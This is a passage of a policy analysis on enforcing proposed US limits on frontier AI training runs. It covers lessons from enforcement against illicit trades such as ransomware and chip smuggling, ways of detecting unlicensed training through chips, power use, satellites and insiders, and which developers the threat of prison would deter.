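The rule on rented chips may provide the clearest test. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate this forecast, since it wants the rule relaxed. If the forecast is roughly right, though, Moonshot doesn't believe it could replace the rented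 computing with smuggled chips. Smugglers can evidently deliver thousands of chips at a time, but a leading laboratory needs a large, steady supply and technical support, which Nvidia refuses to provide for diverted machines.

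## What separates the offences that shrank from those that did not

Enforcement had a large, lasting effect in only two of the six trades. The biggest cryptocurrency exchanges accepted American rules, and China probably has far less bitcoin mining than it would have had without its ban. Paid cyberattacks and online drug sales recovered within weeks or months, and other ransomware gangs took over much of LockBit's business. Nobody can yet tell whether prosecutions have reduced chip smuggling.

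Five features might explain the difference:

- whether the authorities can identify the offenders
- whether the offenders have assets, careers and customers within the law's reach
- whether other people can quickly replace them
- whether they depend on a chokepoint
- whether they have a lawful way to get most of what they want

In Becker's model, identification raises the probability of punishment, exposed assets increase what the offender stands to lose, and a lawful alternative raises the value of obeying. The model describes one person's choice, so it leaves out whether someone else will replace an offender who quits, which determines whether crime falls. A chokepoint can stop even someone who doesn't fear punishment.

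| Offence | Lasting effect of enforcement | Identifiable? | Assets, careers and customers within reach? | Quickly replaced? | Chokepoint? | Lawful alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid attack services | Little or none | Sometimes | Many owners, but few assets | Yes | Weak: payment firms, wholesale suppliers | No |
| Drug markets | Little or none | Rarely, until they slip up | Some sellers and buyers | Yes | Weak: buyers' trust | No |
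| Ransomware | Large for LockBit, small for the trade | Leaders, eventually | Mostly not | Yes | Weak: shared hosting, affiliates' trust | No |
| Cryptocurrency businesses | Large for the biggest exchanges | Yes | Yes | Partly: customers can switch | Strong: banks | Yes |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Large in China, none worldwide | Large sites, yes | Yes | Abroad, within months | Strong: electricity | Only abroad |
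| Chip smuggling | Unknown | Often, but years later | Middlemen yes, Chinese buyers no | Probably | Strong: chip and server makers | Partly: rented or weaker chips |

These entries are judgements, and some hide large differences within a trade. For example, Tornado Cash has little in common with Binance, although American prosecutors used the same statute against both.

### Which features go with a lasting effect

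The explanation that best fits the outcomes is whether offenders had something valuable within the law's reach. The exchanges had bank accounts and American customers, and the miners had halls of machines connected to the Chinese grid. Ransomware leaders in Russia had almost nothing that an American court could take. Police could reach many booter owners and drug dealers, but few of them had a lawful business that a conviction would ruin.

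Whether an offence had a strong chokepoint matches the pattern nearly as well. Banks, power companies and chip makers are easy to identify and hard to replace, and they have far more to lose than one illegal customer is worth, so governments can often get them to cut offenders off. Some of the lasting effect in mining and cryptocurrency is therefore incapacitation, meaning that offenders were unable to continue, so both cases are weaker evidence for deterrence than they first appear.

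In all three trades that recovered, others quickly replaced the offenders who stopped. A law can still succeed against particular offenders when this happens. BitMEX introduced identity checks and most Chinese miners switched off, even though rival exchanges took some of BitMEX's customers and foreign miners made up for the Chinese ones. Whether replacement matters depends on what the law is for. China could reduce its own electricity use even if mining moved to Texas, but a law meant to prevent a dangerous AI model fails if anyone else trains it.

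The authorities have to identify offenders to punish them, but identification does not ensure punishment. LockBit's alleged leader has stayed out of prison since the United States published his name and photograph.

A lawful alternative isn't essential either, since Chinese miners had none at home and most stopped anyway. But having one probably makes people more willing to comply. An exchange that registered could keep most of its business, so the threat of punishment only had to outweigh the cost of following the rules.

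### Longer sentences

Longer maximum sentences are not associated with more lasting effects. An American court sentenced the founder of Silk Road to life without parole, and LockBit's alleged leader faces up to 185 years, but darknet drug markets and ransomware both carried on. By contrast, unlicensed money transmission carries a maximum of five years, and China's ban on cryptocurrency mining created no crime.

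Legislatures tend to threaten the longest sentences for the crimes they most fear, some of which are also the hardest to stop, so the persistence of those crimes does not show that harsh sentences backfire. Comparisons within a single trade avoid this problem, but they also provide little evidence that harsher sentences deter more. Booter attacks fell after some prison sentences but not others, and online drug sales rose after the life sentence.

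Some evidence points the other way. Cumming, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Banking system stability*, studied cybercrime laws in 132 countries between 1990 and 2021 and found that recorded cyber incidents and financial losses fell after countries passed them. Banks also became more stable, especially in countries with longer maximum prison terms. But the study compared prison terms with bank stability rather than the number of attacks, and banks also benefit from depositors' confidence and from security rules in some of the laws.

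Cumming and colleagues found that the effect on banks was also larger in countries with more extradition treaties and a stronger rule of law. That fits Becker's model, in which a longer sentence matters more when punishment is likely. Adding ten years to a sentence adds five years to the expected punishment if the chance of serving it is 50 per cent, but less than four months if the chance is 3 per cent.

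### Cases that fit badly

Going by the table, LockBit should have recovered, but it lost its affiliates' trust, which none of the five features really captures. Counting trust as a chokepoint would require definitions so loose that the table could explain any outcome.

Tornado Cash is hard to explain for a different reason. Nobody could switch it off, and its users were hard to identify, yet its traffic collapsed and didn't recover when the sanctions ended. Pressure on intermediaries can explain the collapse, but it doesn't explain the failure to recover as easily, unless users had found other tools.

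Chinese mining scores well on identification, exposure and chokepoints, but much of it survives, apparently because local officials had little reason to stop it. Chokepoints work only if the people who control them are willing to use them, and the alleged deception inside Super Micro suggests that chip controls have the same weakness.

### How much six cases can show

Six selected cases can suggest a pattern but not prove one. The outcome for chip smuggling is unknown, which leaves five cases to compare on five features. If a coin toss decided whether each feature was present in each case, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that at least one feature matched the outcome in all five cases, and about a 65 per cent chance that at least one matched in four or more.

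The features also tend to occur together. A large exchange is easy to identify, depends on banks and has a legal business to protect, so we can't tell from its compliance which of these mattered most. Anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case turned out, which makes it tempting to score doubtful entries to fit the outcome.

The choice of cases probably makes enforcement look less effective than it is. Researchers study takedowns and trials, which happen only when people break the law, so a ban that deterred everyone would leave almost nothing to study. Hardly anyone runs an unlicensed nuclear reactor, for example, though the cost and difficulty may explain that as well as the law does.

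### A test of international cooperation

The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, allows a better test of whether a law's reach affects deterrence. Its members agree to outlaw computer attacks, preserve evidence for each other and extradite suspects. It doesn't set prison terms, so if it deters attackers, the most likely reason is that they expect a greater chance of punishment.

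*Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) examined denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The attackers had forged random return addresses, so the victims' replies scattered across the internet, where monitoring equipment could pick some of them up. The study compared the number of victims per internet-connected computer before and after each of 23 countries began to enforce the treaty, using countries that had not joined as a control group. It also adjusted for each country's existing trend, wealth, unemployment and domestic cybercrime laws.

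Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by at least 11.8 per cent. One researcher's university in Hong Kong reports a fall of up to 68.7 per cent in countries that enforced the whole treaty (HKUST, 2017). Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, which exempt a country from parts of a treaty, and attacks did not decline there. This difference suggests that attackers cared whether police in different countries could share evidence.

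Posts that Hui and colleagues collected from a hacking forum make this plausible. One user recommended a proxy server in another country because its owner wouldn't have to give foreign police the user's address. Another guessed that an American hacker had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a visit from the authorities and a European one 40 to 50 per cent. Both guesses are far higher than the share of booter owners, about 3.4 per cent, whom American and British authorities later charged or arrested. The posts are only anecdotes, and most were written after the study period.

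Some attacks moved instead of stopping. Attacks increased in countries outside the treaty, especially those with a larger share of their network connections to members. The main estimate compares members with non-members, so it may be much larger than the fall in attacks worldwide. For example, if each group suffered 100 attacks and six then moved from members to non-members, members would have 94 and non-members 106, a difference of 11 per cent, although the total had not changed.

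The estimates also vary a lot with the year and method. The figures in the study's appendices, converted into percentages, show about 28 per cent more attacks in enforcing countries in 2004, no significant difference in 2005, and 22 to 34 per cent fewer in each of the next three years. A simpler comparison, between countries that began enforcement in 2006 and those that never did, gives a fall of about 44 per cent. Countries also chose whether and when to join, and 20 of the 23 introduced their own cybercrime laws during the same period. The researchers adjusted for those laws but couldn't measure everything else that might have changed, such as how seriously local police took the problem.

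An earlier paper by the same team, *Marginal deterrence in the enforcement of law* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2013), is harder to reconcile with the result. It used five years of data on 240 countries and territories and found that enforcing the treaty increased the intensity of attacks by 43 to 52 per cent and did not significantly reduce a country's chance of being a target. The two papers measure attacks differently, so both could be right, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 11.8 per cent figure.

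The 2013 paper's explanation is a failure of marginal deterrence, the practice of giving offenders a reason to choose a smaller crime over a larger one. If a small attack already risks serious punishment, an attacker may as well launch a big one. An AI law could create the same problem if a training run just over the compute threshold carried the same penalty as one a hundred times larger.

There seems to be no direct replication with newer attack data. Two older studies looked at where attacks came from rather than whom they hit. Png, Wang and Wang (2008), in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, matched attack records from 15 countries with 192 news reports of arrests, trials and similar action. They found limited evidence that enforcement reduced attacks from the same country, but attacks from other countries rose substantially after American enforcement.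 The records locate the attacking computers, not the people controlling them, so some attackers may have switched to hijacked machines abroad.

Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, found that signing the Convention was associated with roughly 16 to 25 per cent fewer attacks from a country, but that ratifying it had no significant effect. That is odd, because the treaty binds a country only once it ratifies. Governments may have signed when they were already taking cybercrime more seriously.

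Russia has never joined the Convention. In July 2025 police in several countries acted against NoName057, a pro-Russian group that recruits volunteers for denial-of-service attacks, and Germany issued warrants for six suspects living in Russia. *Societal Cost DDoS Attacks* (Alvarez, 2025) notes that the group's attack platform stopped targeting victims on 15 July and resumed on 23 July. A treaty on AI training could work with far fewer members than one on cyberattacks, because few countries have enough chips for a frontier run. But any one of those countries could still shelter a developer if it refused to join.

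## Whether an unlicensed training run could be detected

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, needs a building large enough for satellites and power companies to detect. But a building full of AI chips looks much the same from outside whether or not the work inside is lawful. To prove that a company trained a model without permission, investigators would probably need its records or help from its staff.

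### Chips and megawatts

Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, an H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second completes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

A 10²⁶ run would therefore occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. A 10²⁵ run, the smallest that the Sanders–Casar pause would cover, would occupy about 2,900.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts an H100's power use in practice at about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses defaults that add 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and other overheads at a large AI data centre. With 40 per cent added, the 10²⁶ run draws about 40 megawatts, as much as 34,000 American households use, and the 10²⁵ run draws about 4 megawatts.

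Newer chips need less electricity for the same amount of computation. Parshall's figures imply that eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can do as much computation as about 18 H100s, using not much more electricity than eight H100s. The table compares the two thresholds with the largest known runs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest run it knows of. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the biggest models of 2026, whose developers have not published a figure.

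| Run | Operations | H100s for 100 days | Power | B200s for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar pause | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| FRONTIER Act threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW | 64,000 | 130 MW |
| Largest 2026 models (forum estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 380,000 | 530 MW | 170,000 | 330 MW |

Both thresholds are small compared with the capacity of the largest data centres. In November 2026 the computing equipment at New Carlisle, the Amazon site that Anthropic uses, could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis has slightly less power but more computing capacity, equal to 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use 2 per cent of Colossus 2 for 100 days, or all of it for two days. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven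 months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

### Chip purchases

Someone who wants 29,000 advanced chips has few places to get them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory used with the processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that with so few makers, governments could follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre, or in the worst case stop production.

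The supply of advanced chips is the strongest chokepoint in any of the trades discussed so far, but no government yet uses it to detect unlicensed training. A register of each chip's location is still only a proposal. Congress also can't directly give orders to TSMC or ASML, although American export rules do cover many foreign products made with American technology.

Chips already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI had used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it couldn't name. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to around a million. If those were as fast as H100s, they could handle about 35 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, though nobody knows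 how many of them are in the same place.

Chip purchases are most useful for detecting an unlicensed run when the buyer is new. If a start-up with no customers orders 29,000 chips, officials have an obvious reason to ask what they are for. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and any of them could start an unlicensed run without buying more chips.

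### Power connections and satellite images

A power company will usually know about the site before it opens. A line carrying electricity from a substation to nearby streets typically peaks at about 6.5 megawatts, and even the 10²⁵ run would use more than half of that. Utilities have found far smaller loads. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, a thousandth of what the 10²⁵ run needs. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity its local lines carried with the amount customers' meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that the cannabis farms stealing the electricity used only 20 to 40 kilowatts each.

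However, those utilities were mostly looking for drugs or stolen power. An AI developer can apply for a connection and pay the bill. The power company then learns only that a customer runs something large day and night, which is also true of cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. A 1-megawatt data centre has cooling equipment like a hospital's. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. If the limit is roughly right, satellites would detect a site built for a 10²⁶ run, even one with newer chips, but miss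 one built for a 10²⁵ run.

Thermal images can also show when a site started operating. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that they often show this days or weeks before any public announcement, but SatVu sells the images and so has a commercial interest in the claim. Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits, company statements and news reports, and says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. The method also works abroad. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

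An owner who tries to hide a site has a better chance of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the number needed for the 10²⁶ run. Parshall is more optimistic about detection in the United States. Even a developer who took two years over a run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to mask that load. Inspectors could visit all of them in a few months.

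Developers can also spread a run across many smaller sites, though this requires some extra computation. Parshall estimates that looking for such a network would in many scenarios take about as many inspections as the federal workplace-safety agency carries out, around 30,000 a year. That is expensive but not unreasonable if a government is willing to treat AI training as seriously as workplace safety.

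### The work inside the building

None of this evidence shows what the chips are doing. Epoch AI admits that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre "we may still be in the dark about who uses it", according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. The leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so an illegal run could resemble a great deal of other activity.

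The easiest place to hide an unlicensed training run is inside a large, legal data centre. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the biggest site could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. An outside estimate of Colossus 2's power use may be off by 40 per cent, so it can't reveal a run that uses 2 per cent of that power.

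If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has good evidence of the run. Its billing and fraud systems already record most of what a regulator would want, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At $2 an hour per chip, a common price in 2025, the 10²⁶ run would cost about $140 million, and no cloud company would overlook a customer that large. But the company may not know who is behind the account. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI sought identity checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies gives providers a new reason to check. Google and Meta can train on their own machines, so they have no outside supplier that could report them.

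Researchers have proposed tools to close this gap, mainly for treaties between governments that distrust each other. The fullest survey, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check what large numbers of AI chips are doing.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs ran | Some chips have them, but existing versions are probably hackable |
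| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the data traffic matches the declared work | Proposed; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | How much computing took place, and of what kind | Meters exist; the analysis is experimental |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know | Common in other industries |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the company's account | Usable now, with uncertain results |
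| Intelligence work | Hidden sites and undeclared runs | In use for other purposes, with uncertain results |

The technical methods are the least ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that operators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have done much more work on them. The sensors would also have a margin of error large enough to hide a small share of a site's computing, and two per cent of Colossus 2 might well fall within that margin.

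The most visible progress since then has been in power metering. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving customers produces a more irregular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated both and wrote a program to look for the rhythm in five-minute recordings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program caught at least 96 per cent of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other recordings. There are 288 such recordings in a day, so a lawful site would set off about three false alarms a day unless inspectors combined the results.

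Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured real hardware for 23.4 hours. After learning what permitted work looked like, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the intervals in which forbidden training took place, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the recording of permitted work it learns from is corrupt, it can miss training without any sign that something is wrong. Nobody has yet published a test of either method at a working data centre with thousands of chips.

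*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping a tamper-proof summary of all the data that enters and leaves a site. An inspector could later ask the operator to show that the declared work accounts for that data. This would help only at sites the inspector already knows about.

Even a perfect training detector would not settle most cases under a 10²⁶ threshold. Ten lawful runs of just under 10²⁵ operations use nearly as much computing as one unlawful run, so investigators would also have to show that all the operations went into one model. The Sanders–Casar pause would be easier to enforce in this respect, because almost any large training run during it would be illegal.

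An American regulator would have some advantages over a treaty inspector. It could get a warrant, demand documents and question employees, who would commit a separate crime by lying. Developers keep detailed logs and saved copies of a model during training because they need them to restart after a fault. Destroying those records would be obstruction of justice and would take the cooperation of several engineers. A regulator with a reason to investigate a particular company would therefore have a good chance of finding out what it had trained.

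The authorities might not discover an unlicensed run in time to stop it. A company could in principle complete 10²⁶ operations at Colossus 2 over a weekend. The prospect of a later investigation can still deter executives who expect to face one, but only live monitoring could stop a run that short.

### Insiders

Employees are the people most likely to give authorities a reason to look for an unlicensed training run. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain the data centres.

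If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting an illegal run, the chance that at least one would report it would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because employees influence each other and a company planning a crime would choose its team carefully. Many staff would also not know whether the company had a licence, unless the law required the company to post it where they could see it.

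The number of people who could reveal a training run may also shrink. Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering. Some people would still be needed, at least to manage the project and keep the data centre running.

American law does little to encourage these people to come forward. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would let employees take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Anyone whose employer retaliated could win back their job and twice their lost pay. The bill covers security flaws and what the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* calls "AI violations", which would presumably include training without a required licence. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will lapse in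 January unless Congress passes it.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act has cosponsors from both parties and the support of 22 whistleblower and AI groups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies discourage staff from reporting. California passed some protections in 2025, but they mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who merely noticed an unlicensed run might not qualify.

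Protection from dismissal is also a weak incentive for someone whose shares in the company are worth millions and would collapse if the report were true. Rewards could make up for that. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Under the same rule, an informant would receive $30 million to $90 million if a developer defied a FRONTIER Act order for 30 days and paid the maximum fine of $300 million. Grassley's bill offers no such reward. Adding one would probably raise the chance of punishment more than any sensor likely to be ready in the next few years, and it would cost the government almost nothing until it collected a fine.

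### How quickly the evidence fades

All these signs get weaker as developers learn to do more with less computation, since a run with a third of the operations needs only a third of the chips and electricity.

Estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the gain at about threefold a year, though its data are prices for running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the training computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that better data may account for much of the improvement. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign for a halt. It looks at how much less computation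 later developers needed to match capabilities that already existed. The 60× figure depends on the author's subjective weighting of different capability levels, and the median across those levels is 16×.

The next table applies each rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, or 29,000 H100s and 40 megawatts for 100 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the run needs less than 10 MW | H100s needed after two years |
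|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 months | 3,200 |
| 10 times | 7 months | 290 |
| 16 times | 6 months | 110 |
| 60 times | 4 months | 8 |

Even at the slowest rate, satellites can no longer reliably spot the run after little more than a year. A dollar also buys 49 per cent more AI chip performance each year, according to Epoch AI, so at the slowest rate the cost of the chips would fall from about $870 million to $44 million in two years.

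The fastest rates probably exaggerate what a small developer could do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research that attributes most of the measured progress to a few methods that help far more in large training runs than in small ones. A gain that a leading company gets at 10²⁶ operations may largely disappear at 10²³. No one has shown that eight chips could soon train a model equal to today's best, so the last row is better read as a warning about extrapolation. A threefold to tenfold fall each year is more plausible, and it is fast enough to cause trouble for any law that sets a fixed threshold.

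Lowering the threshold keeps the law up to date but makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites fails first, because a small data centre looks like any other building and there are far more buildings to check. Tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres hold up fairly well, because officials can deal with each chip or site individually. MIRI's draft treaty already covers clusters as small as 16 H100s, which would use about as much electricity as 20 households. Parshall finds that a site that size would still stand out if it had its own meter, because few businesses use power so steadily through the night. But about 943,000 American commercial buildings use at least that much electricity.

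If the threshold stayed fixed, a regulator would have many more runs to license and inspect, including some that no longer caused concern. Developers first passed 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The newest and most capable models will stay visible for longer, because their developers keep spending more. The computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a company needs more each year to stay ahead. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably can't permanently prevent a given capability from spreading, but could watch the frontier closely enough to understand each new danger and prepare defences before smaller developers catch up. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or expensive research into more efficient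 methods, though Baker and colleagues warn that this would be costly.

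## Which developers the threat of prison would deter

An American court could take away the fortunes, careers and freedom of executives at a large American AI company, but it could reach almost nothing belonging to a foreign government that did the same training run. The table rates six kinds of potential offender by what they would gain from an illegal training run, what American law could take from them, and how easily someone else could do their part.

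| Potential offender | Gain from an illegal run | What American law could take | Easy to replace? | Would prison deter them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives of large US companies | Very large | Freedom, career, the company's business | Only by a few rivals | Mostly, if they expect enforcement |
| Their engineers | Small, since lawful work pays nearly as well | Freedom, career | One at a time, yes | Mostly |
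| Cloud and chip suppliers | A tiny part of their sales | Contracts, export rights, large fines | Chip makers no, cloud companies partly | Yes, if they have a duty to check |
| Small groups with rich backers | Very large | The backers' wealth, the founders' freedom | Yes, while money is available | Most backers, fewer founders |
| Laboratories in countries without a ban | Large | American chips, computing and customers | By other foreign laboratories | No |
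| Governments and their contractors | Military and political power | Very little | By other governments | No |

These ratings are judgements. They rest partly on research into corporate crime and partly on how similar people have behaved under other laws.

### Research on companies as offenders

The fullest review of what deters corporate crime gives little support to relying on a criminal statute alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies and sorted them into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Neither laws nor punitive sanctions alone had a significant effect on companies. Regulatory policy did, but the result varied with the type of study and how researchers measured the effect, while combinations worked more consistently.

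Schell-Busey and colleagues therefore recommend a mix of measures, and point to "responsive regulation", an approach from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. An inspector starts with advice and warnings, then moves to fines, suspension of the licence and finally prosecution if the company keeps refusing to comply. The Sanders–Casar bill's charters and monitoring would allow something similar once the new department was running, but during the pause officials would have little to offer a company in return for cooperating.

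The review by Schell-Busey and colleagues has serious limits. The category "corporate crime" covers offences as different as pollution and accounting fraud, and an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research for policymakers, has low confidence in the review. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the team's diligence but noted that most of the tests had too few good studies. Courts also seldom imprison executives, so researchers have had few chances to measure how a real risk of prison would affect corporate crime.

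Newer research supports the earlier findings on inspections and finds that publicity also deters violations. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases that the American workplace-safety agency issued when a company's penalty exceeded a set amount. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise alike, so Johnson could isolate the effect of publicity. A single press release led other workplaces to improve as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

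Large companies still break the law when they expect to get away with it. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck and colleagues looked at companies that had to change auditors when Arthur Andersen collapsed, since the new auditors had reason to check the old accounts carefully. They estimated that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year, and that normally only a third of frauds are detected. These companies, too, have valuable businesses and well-paid executives to lose. A frontier training run is harder to hide than a false entry in the accounts, but a company with its own data centres might still think it could hide one.

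### Large American companies and their executives

The leading American developers are highly exposed to US law because their offices, chips and customers are mostly in the United States and their leaders are publicly known.

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 would expose it further. A listed company has to tell investors about serious legal risks, so hiding an illegal run would probably mean lying in its public reports, which is a separate crime. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that a trust would elect most of the board, while the seven co-founders would together hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders could do little to restrain the founders, but prosecutors would need to question only a few people about any decision to break the law.

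The founders have also each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, so extra profit should tempt them less than it would most executives, and a fine should worry them less. A more likely motive for breaking a ban is the belief that a less careful developer will get there first. The bill's findings, in the text published by the Office of Sen. Sanders, cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. An American law could reassure them about their American rivals but not about Chinese ones.

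Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei has since proposed a law to slow advanced development, and that some safety experts objected that it would still allow dangerous progress. Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". An executive who asks for a law to slow development would probably obey it, but might less willingly obey one that stopped development completely.

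A large company therefore seems unlikely to defy the law openly. It would more probably challenge the law in court, argue that a particular run fell below the threshold, and lobby for exemptions. Binance and BitMEX broke the law because they thought they could secretly keep their American customers. An AI company might likewise train a model in secret if it planned to use it only for its own research, and a record of presidential pardons for rich offenders would encourage it. Inspectors inside the data centres would do more to prevent this than longer prison sentences.

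### Engineers

An engineer has much less to gain than the company. Suppose an illegal project pays $300,000 a year more than a lawful job that pays $1 million. If the engineer sees a 5 per cent chance of a conviction that would cost ten years of the lawful salary, the expected loss is $500,000. That is more than the first year's extra pay, even without counting time in prison.

Some engineers would welcome an excuse to stop. Several employees of leading companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a statement that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence, according to Fortune. The endorsers are a small, self-selected group, so their support doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

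A developer would not need most of the people who can do frontier AI work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If 10,000 people could do the work and the law deterred nine in ten, 1,000 would remain, several times the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4.

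A developer would have difficulty finding people willing to work on an unlicensed project. If one in ten is willing, it has to approach about 1,000 people to recruit 100, and about 900 will refuse. If only 1 per cent of those who refuse tell the authorities, nine people will report the project before it starts. A company that already employs the engineers has an easier task, because it can give each of them a small part of the work and say that the lawyers have approved it.

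Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a discouraging precedent. From 2009 to 2015 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests. Many employees knew, but it was road tests by researchers at West Virginia University that first led investigators to the company. American courts sentenced an engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, but he stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. Engineers who know about the case have some reason to refuse a dubious order, since courts can reach them most easily.

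### Cloud companies and chip makers

Suppliers are the easiest to deter. Enough H100 chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $870 million, less than 0.5% of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year, so no sensible executive would risk the rest of the business for one such customer.

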